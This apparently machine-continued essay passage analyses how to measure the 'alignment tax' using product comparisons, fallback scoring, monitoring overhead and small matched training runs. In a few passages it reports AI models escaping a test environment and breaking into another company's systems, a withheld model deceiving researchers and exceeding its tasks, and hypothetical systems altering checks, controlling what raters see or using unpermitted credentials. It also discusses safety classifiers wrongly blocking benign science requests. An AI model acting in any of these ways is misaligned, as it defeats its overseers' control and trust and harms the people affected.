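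If a developer trains everything together, there may be no suitable checkpoint. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes how the developers of Nemotron 3 Nano train the model on mathematics, coding, structured output and tool use in a single reinforcement learning loop. This limits forgetting, because no subject is absent for long. If the loop also contained safety examples, every checkpoint with most of the reasoning training would also have most of the safety training.

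*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline that trains a separate expert for each area, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions, and then trains a single model to imitate them all. No one expert is therefore an earlier version of the final model. Using the mathematics expert as the baseline for a mathematics test would count everything lost in the imitation as alignment tax, whether or not it had to do with safety. If one of the experts specialised in safety, the developer could repeat the imitation step without it and compare the two resulting models, which would take less compute than repeating all of post-training.

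For a single loop, the equivalent is a second run without the safety examples, which amounts to training a helpful-only model. A developer who can't afford a second full run could copy the model partway through and train one copy with safety examples and the other without them, for the same number of steps. The difference in capability between the copies would be the tax over that stretch of training. Repeating this at several points would show whether the tax was growing, but the differences couldn't be added to get a total, as the taxes of successive stages can, because each new pair would start from a model that had already had some safety training.

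## Comparing the same model with and without its safeguards

Safeguards outside the weights are easier to study than safety training because the developer can switch them off. The developer can then run the same test on the same model with and without the safeguards, and any difference beyond chance comes from them. This doesn't require training a second model or finding a suitable checkpoint.

Anthropic sells two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that run on the same weights. Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse, some of which Anthropic lifts for Mythos 5. The company released both on 9 June 2026, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners, mainly organisations that defend important software.

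### How the safeguards work

Fable 5's new safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for risky requests. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the building of frontier language models, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable 5's answers). For cybersecurity, Anthropic first runs a probe on the model's internal activity in every conversation. Anything the probe flags goes to a second language model, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked.

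In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request falls back to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and the app tells the user. Developers who use the API get a refusal instead, unless they have chosen to let Opus 4.8 retry the request.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic says more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involve no fallback, and that Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5 in those sessions. It also says it tuned the classifiers cautiously to release the model sooner, so they sometimes catch harmless requests.

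The 95% figure suggests a small average tax. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, Mythos 5 scores 11.1 points higher than Opus 4.8. If every session were like that test and 5% of them went entirely to Opus 4.8, the average loss would be about 0.6 points.

Few users are near the average, though, because Anthropic set most biology and chemistry requests to fall back to Opus 4.8. A biologist may get that model nearly all day, while an accountant never sees it. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists fallbacks and refusals on benign science questions among users' complaints about Fable 5. The session figure may also understate the problem if the people most affected have stopped using Fable 5, since their sessions are no longer counted.

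Fallback rates on tests vary just as widely. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions, but only 2% on GDPval-AA, its test of professional work. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to attack a browser component, Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts.

### The tax on each test

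The system card's summary table gives scores for both products on four tests. The baseline is Mythos 5, which Anthropic tested with the safeguards off.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Tax | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 95.5 | 95.0 | 0.5 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder version) | 80.3 | 80.0 | 0.3 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 3.7 | 82.7 |
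| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0.0 | 83.4 |

Three of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The largest gap is on Terminal-Bench, where 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task.

Because the weights are the same, the two products should differ only on tasks where a safeguard intervenes. If *f* is the share of such tasks, *m* is the score that the unrestricted model would get on them, and *r* is the score that the product actually gets, then

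tax = *f* (*m* − *r*).

On Terminal-Bench, 3.7 = 0.209 × (*m* − *r*), so the safeguards lowered the score by about 18 points on the tasks they interrupted. That drop is surprisingly large, since Opus 4.8 scores only 5.3 points below Mythos 5 on the whole test. Mythos 5 may have an unusually large lead on the flagged tasks, or Opus 4.8 may struggle to finish work that another model began. Chance could also explain much of the drop, because Mythos 5's score comes from 445 attempts, and the gap between two such scores can easily be off by a couple of points.

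Anthropic's summary table lists the two products in separate columns, so it does not present Mythos 5's higher scores as Fable 5's. But only these four rows have scores for both. Several coding and office-work rows give only Fable 5's score, and all the science and mathematics rows give only Mythos 5's, even though the launch announcement lists scientific research among the areas where Fable 5 shows exceptional performance. The four tests with both scores involve software and computer use, so their average tax of 1.1 points leaves out the subjects where the safeguards intervene most.

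### Tests on which Fable 5 nearly always falls back

Opus 4.8's score can stand in for Fable 5's on tests where nearly every task falls back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic, for example, doesn't publish Fable 5's results on cybersecurity tests because it found them nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. The same substitution gives rough estimates of the alignment tax on several tests.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Estimated tax |
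|---|---|---|---|
| BioMysteryBench, hard questions (biology) | 46.1 | 40 | 6.1 |
| ProgramBench (rebuilding a program) | 84–93 | 79–88 | about 5 |
| CyberGym (reproducing known security flaws) | 83.8 | 78.1 | 5.7 |
| Firefox 147 (writing a working attack) | 88.4 | 8.8 | 79.6 |

The biology estimate is probably a little high because it assumes that every question would fall back. The cybersecurity estimates may be too low because Opus 4.8 has safeguards of its own. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that, without those safeguards, Opus 4.8 is somewhat more capable than its predecessor, but with them it is only about as capable. An ordinary user whose request falls back could therefore get worse performance than the scores in the table.

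Whether all of this counts as a tax depends on who loses the ability. The safeguard is meant to stop criminals from attacking Firefox, so including those 80 points in an average would be as misleading as counting refused influence campaigns. But security professionals also write attacks, to find out whether a flaw is dangerous, and those who can't get Mythos 5 suffer a real loss. ProgramBench is a clearer example of an unintended loss. Its task is to recreate a program from its compiled form and documentation, which has many innocent uses, but the cybersecurity classifiers block the whole category.

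### How to score a refusal

When Fable 5 refused a question, outside testers could let Opus 4.8 answer and count the result, mark the refusal as a failure, or leave the question out. Organisations chose different options, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026), also from DeepLearning.AI.

The measured tax can change even when the filter behaves identically. In the invented example, the model answered 73 of 100 questions correctly and a filter blocked two of those answers, for a tax of 2 points. If a weaker model had answered only one of those two questions correctly, the tax would have been 1 point. Leaving both questions out of the filtered score gives 71 correct answers from 98, or 72.4%, and an apparent tax of 0.6 points.

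The effect was far larger in a real test. Vals AI, an independent testing company, reports on its results page *Claude Fable 5* (2026) that the API refused so many questions, especially on biology and cybersecurity, that the company used Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Vals AI also calculated scores that counted refusals as failures, which the DeepLearning.AI article reports.

| Treatment of refusals | Vals Index | GPQA Diamond |
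|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 answers instead | 75.14% | 93.18% |
| Refusal counts as failure | 74.92% | 55.56% |

(Vals AI's own page gives the first figure as 75.15%.) The overall index fell by only about a fifth of a point, while the score on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, fell by 37.6 points. The science test must have little or no weight in the index, because such a large fall would otherwise have lowered the index much more. Someone who saw only the index would conclude that the scoring rule hardly matters.

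The 37.6 points are the part of the score that Opus 4.8 supplied (*f* × *r* in the formula), not the tax. Calculating the tax also requires the unrestricted model's score. Anthropic reports 94.1% for Mythos 5 on the same questions, which would make the tax 0.9 points with fallback and 38.5 points if refusals count as failures. The 0.9-point difference is well within the margin of error, particularly since the two scores come from different laboratories.

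Each rule matches a different customer's experience. People who use Anthropic's apps get Opus 4.8's answer automatically, so a tester measuring what these users lose should count that answer. A developer who uses the API without turning on fallback gets no answer, so the refusal is a failure. Counting refusals as failures is too harsh for a developer whose software already retries failed requests on another model.

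If the score counts the fallback model's answers, Anthropic could reduce the tax by making the classifiers more accurate or by giving users a better fallback model. Improving the fallback would help a biologist just as much on a given question, but it wouldn't make the classifiers better at recognising harmless requests. Reporting the fallback rate next to the score lets readers see which of the two has changed.

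Testers also need to know which model gave each answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer. A tester who saved only the answers would have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

### Why the diverted tasks need their own baseline

Leaving out the affected tasks shows how capable Fable 5 is when it does answer. Comparing the score on those tasks with the score on the rest requires more caution. The DeepLearning.AI article reports both scores for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks that a model must complete with tools. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8.

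The difference of 5.2 points is not an alignment tax, because the two groups contain different tasks. The safeguards diverted tasks because of their subject, often science, and these tasks may be easier or harder than the others. If Mythos 5, the unrestricted model, would also have passed 17.6% of the diverted tasks, the safeguards did not lower the score. If it would have passed 30%, they lowered the score on those tasks by 12.4 points. The only way to find out is to run Mythos 5 on the diverted tasks.

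The diverted tasks may have been a little easier than those Fable 5 completed by itself. Working alone, Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of the tasks Fable 5 completed, slightly less than the 17.6% pass rate on the diverted tasks. However, Fable 5 had started some of the diverted tasks before Opus 4.8 took over, which could also have raised that rate.

On the tasks it completed itself, Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 7 points. If the unrestricted model had the same lead on the diverted tasks, the tax on the whole test would be 7 points multiplied by the share of tasks diverted. The published figures are inconsistent about that share. The evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks, which would give an overall pass rate of 21.0%, but the reported rate of 22.0% fits a share of about 15%. The tax would be roughly 1 point with the smaller share and 2.5 with the larger.

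### What outsiders can work out without Mythos 5

The public could not use Mythos 5, so outside testers had no baseline of their own. Some organisations did get access before release. One of them, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested early versions for dangerous abilities in hacking and autonomous work. Anthropic is still the only source of both scores for the ordinary tests in the first table.

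An outsider can still set an upper limit on the tax. On tasks without a fallback, the public product and the unrestricted model are the same. On the rest, the unrestricted model can at most pass every task. The tax therefore can't exceed the share of all tasks that the product failed after a fallback.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a results page for the September version of the model, gives enough data to calculate how often the fallback models succeeded. This time the company used two, Opus 4.8 and the newer Opus 5. Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with their help and 79.03% with fallbacks counted as failures. Fallback affected 23 of the 267 attempts. The scores correspond to 227 and 211 successes, so the fallback models must have completed 16 of the 23.

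That leaves seven failures. If the unrestricted model would have passed all seven, the tax would be 2.6 points (7 ÷ 267), which is the ceiling. A more realistic guess is that it would have passed the 23 diverted tasks at the same rate as the others, 86.5% (211 of 244). That would be about 20 passes, for a tax of about 1.5 points. The ceiling doesn't account for chance, since a model that attempts the same task twice may pass only once. It also assumes that the tester can see every intervention.

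Opus 5 itself falls back to Opus 4.8 when its safeguards flag a request. In Vals AI's July test, counting those fallbacks as failures lowered Opus 5's Terminal-Bench score from 84.64% to 81.27%. Testers should therefore check the fallback model for interventions too.

### What cancels out

Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 cannot measure the effects of anything they share, including all the alignment Anthropic trained into the weights. If harmlessness training made both products worse at mathematics, the difference between them would still be zero.

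In the invented example, the finished product scores 7 points below the helpful-only model, and switching off the filter recovers only 2 of them. Safety training caused the other 5-point loss by changing the model's weights, so it remains when the filter is off. A developer who reported the 2 points as "the alignment tax" would leave out most of it.

Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 also misses losses caused by rules outside the weights when those rules apply to both products. Anthropic requires business customers of both to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, so that it can detect complex attacks. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 under this rule because it would have had to expose its private questions. A company with confidential data might make the same decision and lose the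 use of the model.

The two products also launched at the same price, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic doesn't charge Fable 5's users extra for the classifiers, whatever it spends on running them.

A model described as "without safeguards" may lack only some of them. The partners who defend software got Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, while Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers a version that lacks the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 with the safeguards off are therefore a better guide to the underlying model than to the version either group can use.

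### Safeguards change after release

Developers can change a classifier without retraining the model, so a measured tax can go out of date within days. Anthropic's first safeguard against helping rivals build language models altered Fable 5's abilities while the model was running. Two days after the launch, the company announced that it had replaced this safeguard with a fallback that passed requests to Opus. A tester who counted fallbacks would have missed the original safeguard, because it never passed requests to another model.

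Anthropic then withdrew both products in June and brought them back at the start of July. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier. In over 99% of cases, it blocks the safeguard-evasion technique that had prompted US export controls. A stricter classifier may also block more harmless requests. The June scores were measured with the earlier safeguards and may not hold for the later ones.

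The tests can change as well. Vals AI's page for Fable 5 now shows an overall accuracy of 66.54%, down from 75.15% at launch. The company has probably changed the tests in its index, since the scores for several individual tests, including GPQA Diamond, are the same as before. Someone comparing the two overall figures might blame the new classifier for an 8.6-point drop it didn't cause.

Anthropic has kept this arrangement in later versions. It presented Fable 5.1 in September partly as a response to complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) again describes one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public version. Both versions now cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

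Access to the less restricted version has widened, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes. An approved laboratory could run its own tasks on both versions and measure how much the safeguards hinder its researchers, which would be more relevant to the laboratory than any public benchmark. The June taxes can't substitute for this, because the model and its safeguards have both changed since.

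### Safeguards that cost computation

Some safeguards increase the compute a model's work requires without changing its answers. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a system to monitor its riskiest work after some of its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the system adds about 20% to the compute used for the work it covers.

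This percentage is relative to the cost of the same work without monitoring, not OpenAI's whole computing bill. If the covered work would otherwise cost $100 million, monitoring adds $20 million. Monitoring would add 2% to the whole bill if it covered a tenth of OpenAI's computing, and 10% if it covered half.

The same overhead also gives a different figure depending on what stays fixed. A company that keeps doing the same amount of work needs 20% more computation. A company with a fixed supply of chips can do about 17% less work, because each unit of work now takes 1.2 times as much computation, and 1 ÷ 1.2 is about 83%.

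This would be a 20% performance tax on the covered work by Leike's measure, twice the level he thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market. But OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the monitoring, so they would see no change in scores or price, at least as long as OpenAI absorbs the cost.

OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, and put its largest planned training run on hold. These delays are a time-to-deployment tax, which the 20% doesn't include. Anyone can estimate the overhead of monitoring by running a job with and without it, but the effect of the delays depends on what OpenAI would have trained and released in the meantime.

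## Comparing with a hypothetical system built only for capability

The system OpenAI would have trained and released without its safety work doesn't exist, so any comparison with it is hypothetical. The original arguments about the alignment tax have the same problem on a larger scale, because they depend on how good a system the same money, computing power, talent and time could have produced if nobody had cared about alignment.

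A helpful-only model only partly represents a system built purely for capability, because most of its design comes from a developer who cared about alignment. A developer who ignored alignment from the start might have picked a different architecture, given the system more freedom to act, or spent the safety team's budget on a longer training run.

### What the first arguments compared

Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019) presents the main slide from the talk in which he described the tax. In the passage that Wiktionary quotes, he describes a tension between having an AI that is "robustly trying to do what I want" and having one that is competent. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, noted in a reply to the post that the slide applies the tax to alignment but not to competence. A developer who cared only about capability would still work hard to make the system good at its tasks,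 so that work is the same for the aligned system and the baseline and cancels out when they are compared.

Christiano's two responses to the tax, paying it and reducing it, are both demanding when the tax is measured against this baseline. Paying it means accepting the whole gap in capability between the aligned system and the best one anybody could have built by any method. Christiano's strict target for reducing it is that the share of resources spent on alignment should fall towards zero as systems become more powerful. The tax Leike estimated for InstructGPT would meet that target if the alignment effort stayed the same while models grew.

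Christiano also argued that it is much easier to recognise a competitive method than to measure how far an uncompetitive one falls short. If a method adds almost no computation and rules out no useful technique, we can tell that the tax is close to zero without knowing the hypothetical system's score. But if the method forbids a technique, the tax depends on how valuable that technique is, which may stay unknown for years.

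Yudkowsky compared the development times of two hypothetical projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. The responsible project hurries where it can but keeps its chance of success above 25%, while the reckless one cuts every possible corner. He claimed that the responsible project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. For example, it would need at least three years if the reckless project took two, and at least twelve if the reckless project took ten.

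His evidence is mostly analogy. NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line, and a space probe that nobody can repair after launch needs a lot of extra testing. He also listed work that he thought a careful project might need, such as building a separate AI to inspect the first one and having people approve its major actions, which would limit how fast it could work. These points make a delay plausible, but they don't support 50% in particular.

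The responsible project produces an aligned advanced AI, while the reckless one produces an unaligned superintelligence with no limits on what it can do. If the unaligned system is also more capable, the tax includes the difference in capability as well as the delay.

A developer who saved money by skipping alignment could use it to make the system better, cheaper or earlier. How much each advantage is worth varies widely across the scenarios Kokotajlo sketches. If an AI could rapidly improve itself and give its owner a decisive lead, a project whose system was twice as capable and half the price would still lose if it finished 100 days late. If AI instead took over the economy gradually over several decades, price and performance would decide which systems spread, and a 100-day delay would hardly matter. In a long political struggle between powerful factions, having the most capable AI advisers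 would matter more than having cheap ones.

There is therefore no single best capability-only system. An estimate that gives the hypothetical system the highest score, the lowest cost and the earliest release date has probably counted the same savings from skipping alignment work three times.

### Why nobody builds it

The most obvious obstacle is expense. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Each run took about 20,000 chip-hours on high-end hardware. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the amount of text, so a model with 100 times as many parameters and 20 times as much text would need about 40 million chip-hours. A single comparison would require two such runs.

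Such a system could also be dangerous. A highly capable system with no training to stay within limits might break out of its test environment, as some of OpenAI's models did in 2026. The developer would need strong containment just to test it, and anyone who stole the weights could run it without that containment.

Even with unlimited money and perfect containment, the developer would have to decide which training steps to leave out. Bai and colleagues described aligned behaviour as "just another capability", and much of the training that makes a model useful also makes it better aligned in some sense. Leaving out refusal training is an easy decision, but it is harder to say whether a developer who cared only about capability would train a model to admit uncertainty, ask before deleting files or follow the user's intention over the literal request. Such a developer would probably keep most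 of these behaviours because customers want them, but reasonable evaluators could disagree about which to include.

The assumption of equal talent is doubtful too. Some researchers prefer an employer whose approach to safety they approve of, and a company that abandoned alignment might lose them. The safety researchers it moved to other work might also be less productive there.

### Putting limits on the missing score

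An evaluator can still put bounds on the tax. The hypothetical system must score at least as high as any less aligned system the developer has built within the same budget, because a developer who ignored alignment could have built that one too. In the invented example, the helpful-only model answers 78 of 100 questions correctly and the finished product answers 71. The best capability-only system must therefore score at least 78, so the tax is at least 7 points. It is at most 29 points, because no system can score above 100.

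The engineers' guess of 82 falls between these limits and is easier to check in parts. The helpful-only model accounts for 78. A model with no training in honesty would guess more often and reach 80, as supposed earlier. The last two points would have to come from spending the alignment budget on capability.

Suppose each doubling of the training computation adds three points to the score. Two more points would then require 2^(2/3), or about 1.59, times as much computation. Removing alignment would free that much only if alignment had used about 37% of the total computation. If it had used 10%, the extra computation would add only about half a point, and the engineers would have to explain the other point and a half. They might reasonably answer that a developer free of alignment constraints would find better designs, but that part of the guess is very hard to check.

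### Whether the tax could be negative

Some people argue that alignment makes systems better, so the tax is negative. AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, made this argument in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024). Its main example is RLHF, which reduces harmful output and is used by all the leading developers. AE Studio thinks they adopted it to stay competitive, and probably not out of concern about catastrophe. It also points out that GPT-4 is far more useful than its raw version. It cites OpenAI's o1 reasoning models as evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both ability and safety, and reports that they improved fourfold on a difficult test of resisting attempts to provoke harmful answers.

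The GPT-4 example, like the comparison showing InstructGPT's gains over GPT-3, uses the raw pretrained model as the baseline. One reader objected in the comments that RLHF would probably have improved capabilities even more if raters had rewarded only helpfulness, ignoring harm. A developer who cared only about capability would therefore use this helpful-only RLHF, and most of the gain would disappear with that system as the baseline.

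The evidence from o1 has a similar weakness, because a developer who cared only about capability would certainly train models to reason. Huang and colleagues also found in their experiments that reasoning training doesn't always improve safety.

Against the best possible capability-only system, a negative tax is impossible by definition. Let S be the set of all systems that a developer could build with its resources, and let A be the aligned systems among them. Then

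tax = (highest Φ in S) − (highest Φ in A) ≥ 0,

because every system in A is also in S. If an aligned system had the highest score of all, a developer who cared only about scores would build that one, and the tax would be zero.

AE Studio could accept this and keep most of its argument, so much of the disagreement is about terminology. In its replies to comments, AE Studio hopes for safety techniques so useful that even "greedy capitalists" would have to adopt them. Such a technique would have a tax of zero by this definition, and nobody would gain anything by leaving it out, which is the outcome AE Studio wants.

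A negative tax is possible when the comparison is with real companies, because they don't know about every option. Some people in the industry use the term "alignment windfall" for an investment that a company expects both to help align future powerful AI and to increase its profits within 3 to 12 months. For instance, a firm selling an AI research assistant might win customers by splitting each question into small steps that people can check. The baseline is then what the company would have earned without the investment. Start-ups often plan only a month or two ahead, so they may overlook such profitable methods until somebody points them out.

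AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* uses the F-16 fighter as a parallel. Military leaders at first thought its designers were naive for insisting on a light aircraft. The F-16's success is good evidence that those leaders misjudged which designs were best, but it doesn't show that designers who were free to choose any weight and understood the advantages of a light aircraft would have built a worse aircraft.

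A more serious objection, from another comment on the 2024 post, is that alignment research could make AI more useful on average while the easiest safe route to transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society) remained harder than the easiest dangerous route. AE Studio agreed that both could be true. RLHF is evidence only that some alignment work pays for itself, and AE Studio itself doubts that RLHF will work for much more advanced systems. If those systems need other methods, the commercial success of RLHF is weak evidence of what those methods will cost.

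### Training matched twins at small scale

Researchers can't build the hypothetical system at full size, but they can train pairs of small models that differ in one alignment measure. Tice and colleagues tested whether pretraining text about AI affects how a model later behaves. They trained one version on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents in which AI systems behave well in difficult situations, and another on the ordinary text alone. The artificial documents made up about 1% of the first version's training text. The researchers also trained two versions with a smaller number of documents added late in pretraining.

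They measured alignment with 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. They had written training documents to match some of these questions. On those questions, before instruction and preference training, the model trained without the documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with them did so 9% of the time. On the remaining questions, the rates were 40% and 6%. All the versions then received the same instruction and preference training. Afterwards, when the two models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, their rates on the first set of questions were 34% and 9%.

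The table shows the finished models' capability scores in percent. "Late documents" refers to the version trained on the documents only in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining.

| Test | Ordinary text | Documents throughout | Tax | Late documents | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 85 | 74 | 11 | 83 | 2 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 66 | 55 | 11 | 63 | 3 |
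| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35 | 30 | 5 | 36 | −1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53 | 51 | 2 | 47 | 6 |
| CUTE (spelling and characters) | 33 | 31 | 2 | 32 | 1 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 11 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62 | 62 | 0 | 61 | 1 |
| Average | 49.3 | 44.7 | 4.6 | 47.4 | 1.9 |

Tice and colleagues report an average loss of 2 to 4 percentage points, calculated from rounded averages, and call it a minimal safety tax. That seems generous for the version with documents throughout. PIQA questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The matching version with ordinary text scored 16 points above that and the aligned one only 5, a loss of more than two-thirds of the margin over guessing. The researchers also write that MMLU scores stayed largely consistent, although both versions with late documents lost six points on that test.

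Some of these differences may have nothing to do with alignment. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the training with different random starting points, so they don't know how much two runs of the same recipe would differ. Adding documents throughout pretraining also changed the order of the other text. Another version, trained with most discussion of AI removed and no documents added, may indicate how large the chance variation is. Its average score fell by 1.4 points, and half of that came from a five-point drop on the spelling test, though there is no obvious reason why removing text about AI should make a model worse at spelling.

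The ordinary text also had an advantage. Its creators had tuned it to do well on several of the tests in the table, including the four with the largest losses, so almost any untuned addition might have lowered those scores. A third twin with the same amount of unrelated new text would show how much of the loss came from the alignment documents.

None of these models is a capability-only system. All had the same later training, which included about 150,000 safety examples, so any loss from those examples cancels out when the models are compared. Researchers could omit the examples from one twin, but its training would still follow a recipe designed for a mixture of aims. A team that cared only about capability would redesign the recipe. A twin therefore shows the tax of one safety measure, but gives only a lower limit on the capability of the best system without that measure.

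The twin with ordinary text started from a checkpoint made for *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an earlier project on filtering pretraining text. According to Tice and colleagues, such filtering can leave a model deeply ignorant of chosen technical topics. The tax from this filtering must be calculated differently, because ignorance of those topics is the filter's purpose. Only losses on other subjects should count, including legitimate neighbouring subjects that the filter removes by accident.

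The larger difficulty is extrapolating from small twins to a frontier system. Tice and colleagues say that nobody knows how their method's effects change with scale. When Bai and colleagues tested models without worked examples in the prompt, they found a tax on small models and a bonus on large ones, so the effect can change sign. If researchers trained pairs with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters and measured taxes of 4, 3 and 2 points, they could extend the trend of 1 point per tenfold increase in size and predict a tax of 1 point at a trillion parameters. With a standard error of 1 point on each measurement, the prediction would have a standard error of about 1.5 points and a 95% range from −2 to 4. Even that range assumes the trend continues beyond 100 billion parameters, which the data can't show.

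Some alignment taxes don't appear in small models. The 6.9-billion-parameter models couldn't use tools or carry out long tasks, so respecting a permission check couldn't lower their scores.

### Models that developers withhold

Developers occasionally finish a more capable model and decide that it isn't safe enough to release. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model promised to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. Gangwar also cites press reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside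 its assigned tasks.

GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to the hypothetical system than a small twin is, because it is a real frontier model that a less cautious company might have sold. But OpenAI had presumably tried to align it, so it is the result of alignment work that fell short. It may be quite different from what OpenAI could have built without attempting any alignment.

Cancelling the release imposes a time-to-deployment tax. If the cancelled model would have scored five points more than the one already on sale, and its replacement arrives two months late, customers go without that improvement for two months. After that, the lasting performance tax is any gap between the cancelled model and its replacement. The gap could be zero if OpenAI can correct the behaviour without reducing the model's abilities, or large if the model was good at working alone partly because it ignored limits.

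Outsiders can't calculate either figure, because GPT-6.1 Astra has no public score. They can't run the model, and OpenAI has little commercial reason to advertise the abilities of a product that nobody can buy. A score would still be useful, particularly next to the score of a corrected version that passed the safety tests.

Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI also had much stronger models in-house than the ones they sold. Only part of the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one is alignment tax, since a developer always needs time to finish and test a new model and may hold one back because it is too expensive to run. To separate these reasons, an evaluator would need to know when the developer would have released the model if the safety tests had gone well.

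### Baselines that cheat

A system trained only to get high scores may learn to cheat. If a coding task counts as complete when automatic checks pass, a model can either solve the problem or alter the checks. Training that rewards only the result makes both more likely. The hypothetical baseline would have the most training of this kind and the least training against cheating, so its score is likely to be the most inflated.

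Christiano has described an unsafe design that searches through possible sequences of actions, predicts what people would observe after each, and chooses the sequences it expects them to rate most highly. The system can earn a high rating by making things go well or by controlling what people see. Christiano thought controlling what people see would often be much easier, and that people would find it very hard to detect in a system more capable than themselves. The system would look extremely capable either way on any test that relies on those ratings.

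In the invented example, suppose the capability-only system took the answers to five questions from a file it wasn't supposed to open, but could have solved two of them itself. Its score without cheating would be 82 − 5 + 2 = 79, and the tax on the finished product would be 8 points instead of 11. A company that relied on the higher figure would overestimate how much it was giving up for alignment.

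Testers can keep answers out of reach, read samples of the baseline system's working and rescore any task on which it cheated. They need to do the same for the aligned system, since correcting only the baseline would make the tax look too small. The corrected figure may still be too high, because a more capable system will probably be better at hiding its cheating.

An agent can break a rule and still produce a real result. If it repairs a program by using a password it had no permission to use, the customer gets a working program, while the owner of the password bears the risk. A regulator might refuse to count that result, but an evaluator asking whether aligned systems can compete has to count it, because some customers would pay for it. An agent that alters the checks on a program instead of repairing it has produced nothing of value and should score zero.

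## Comparing with a competitor's product

Customers choose between the products on sale. They can't buy the system a developer might have built by ignoring alignment, or its helpful-only model, or an old checkpoint. So a company that fears its safety work is driving customers away should compare its product with the ones they could switch to. Regulators have reason to make the same comparison, because a safety rule does little good if customers respond by switching to a less careful supplier.

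The right competing product to use as a baseline depends on the customer. A programmer may be choosing between two coding agents, while a hospital with confidential records may be choosing between a hosted model and one it can download and run itself.

### DALL·E 2 and its rivals

DALL·E 2's less restricted rivals were more widely adopted in 2022, but that doesn't show how many customers OpenAI lost because of its restrictions. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike calls the link between restrictions and adoption "only correlation", because the products differed in several other ways.

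The products differed in more than their restrictions. Anyone with a suitable graphics card could download Stable Diffusion, run it for free and modify it. Midjourney worked inside the chat app Discord, where users could see and copy each other's ideas. DALL·E 2 ran only on OpenAI's servers and had a waiting list until September 2022. To attribute the difference in adoption to the restrictions, an evaluator would need to know how many people would have chosen an unrestricted DALL·E 2 with the same price and waiting list.

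Even the waiting list is hard to classify. OpenAI admitted people gradually, partly so that it could find and fix safety problems, so some of the delay was an alignment tax. An evaluator who treated the whole delay as an ordinary business difference would underestimate the tax.

### What the gap contains

Let P be the score a developer could have reached with its resources by ignoring alignment, and let T be the tax on its actual product, which therefore scores P − T. With the rival as the baseline, the measured gap is

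(P_rival − T_rival) − (P_own − T_own) = (P_rival − P_own) + (T_own − T_rival).

The first bracket on the right contains every difference in computing power, training data, talent and release date. The gap equals the developer's own tax only if the rival's advantage in that bracket equals the rival's own tax. This is true if the rival has no advantage and no tax, but otherwise it would be a coincidence.

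In the invented example, the developer's product scores 71 and its engineers think it could have reached 82, for a tax of 11 points. The competitor scores 70. Any of the following could be true of the competitor:

| Competitor's score if it had ignored alignment | Competitor's tax | Competitor's actual score | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 70 | −1 |
| 77 | 7 | 70 | −1 |
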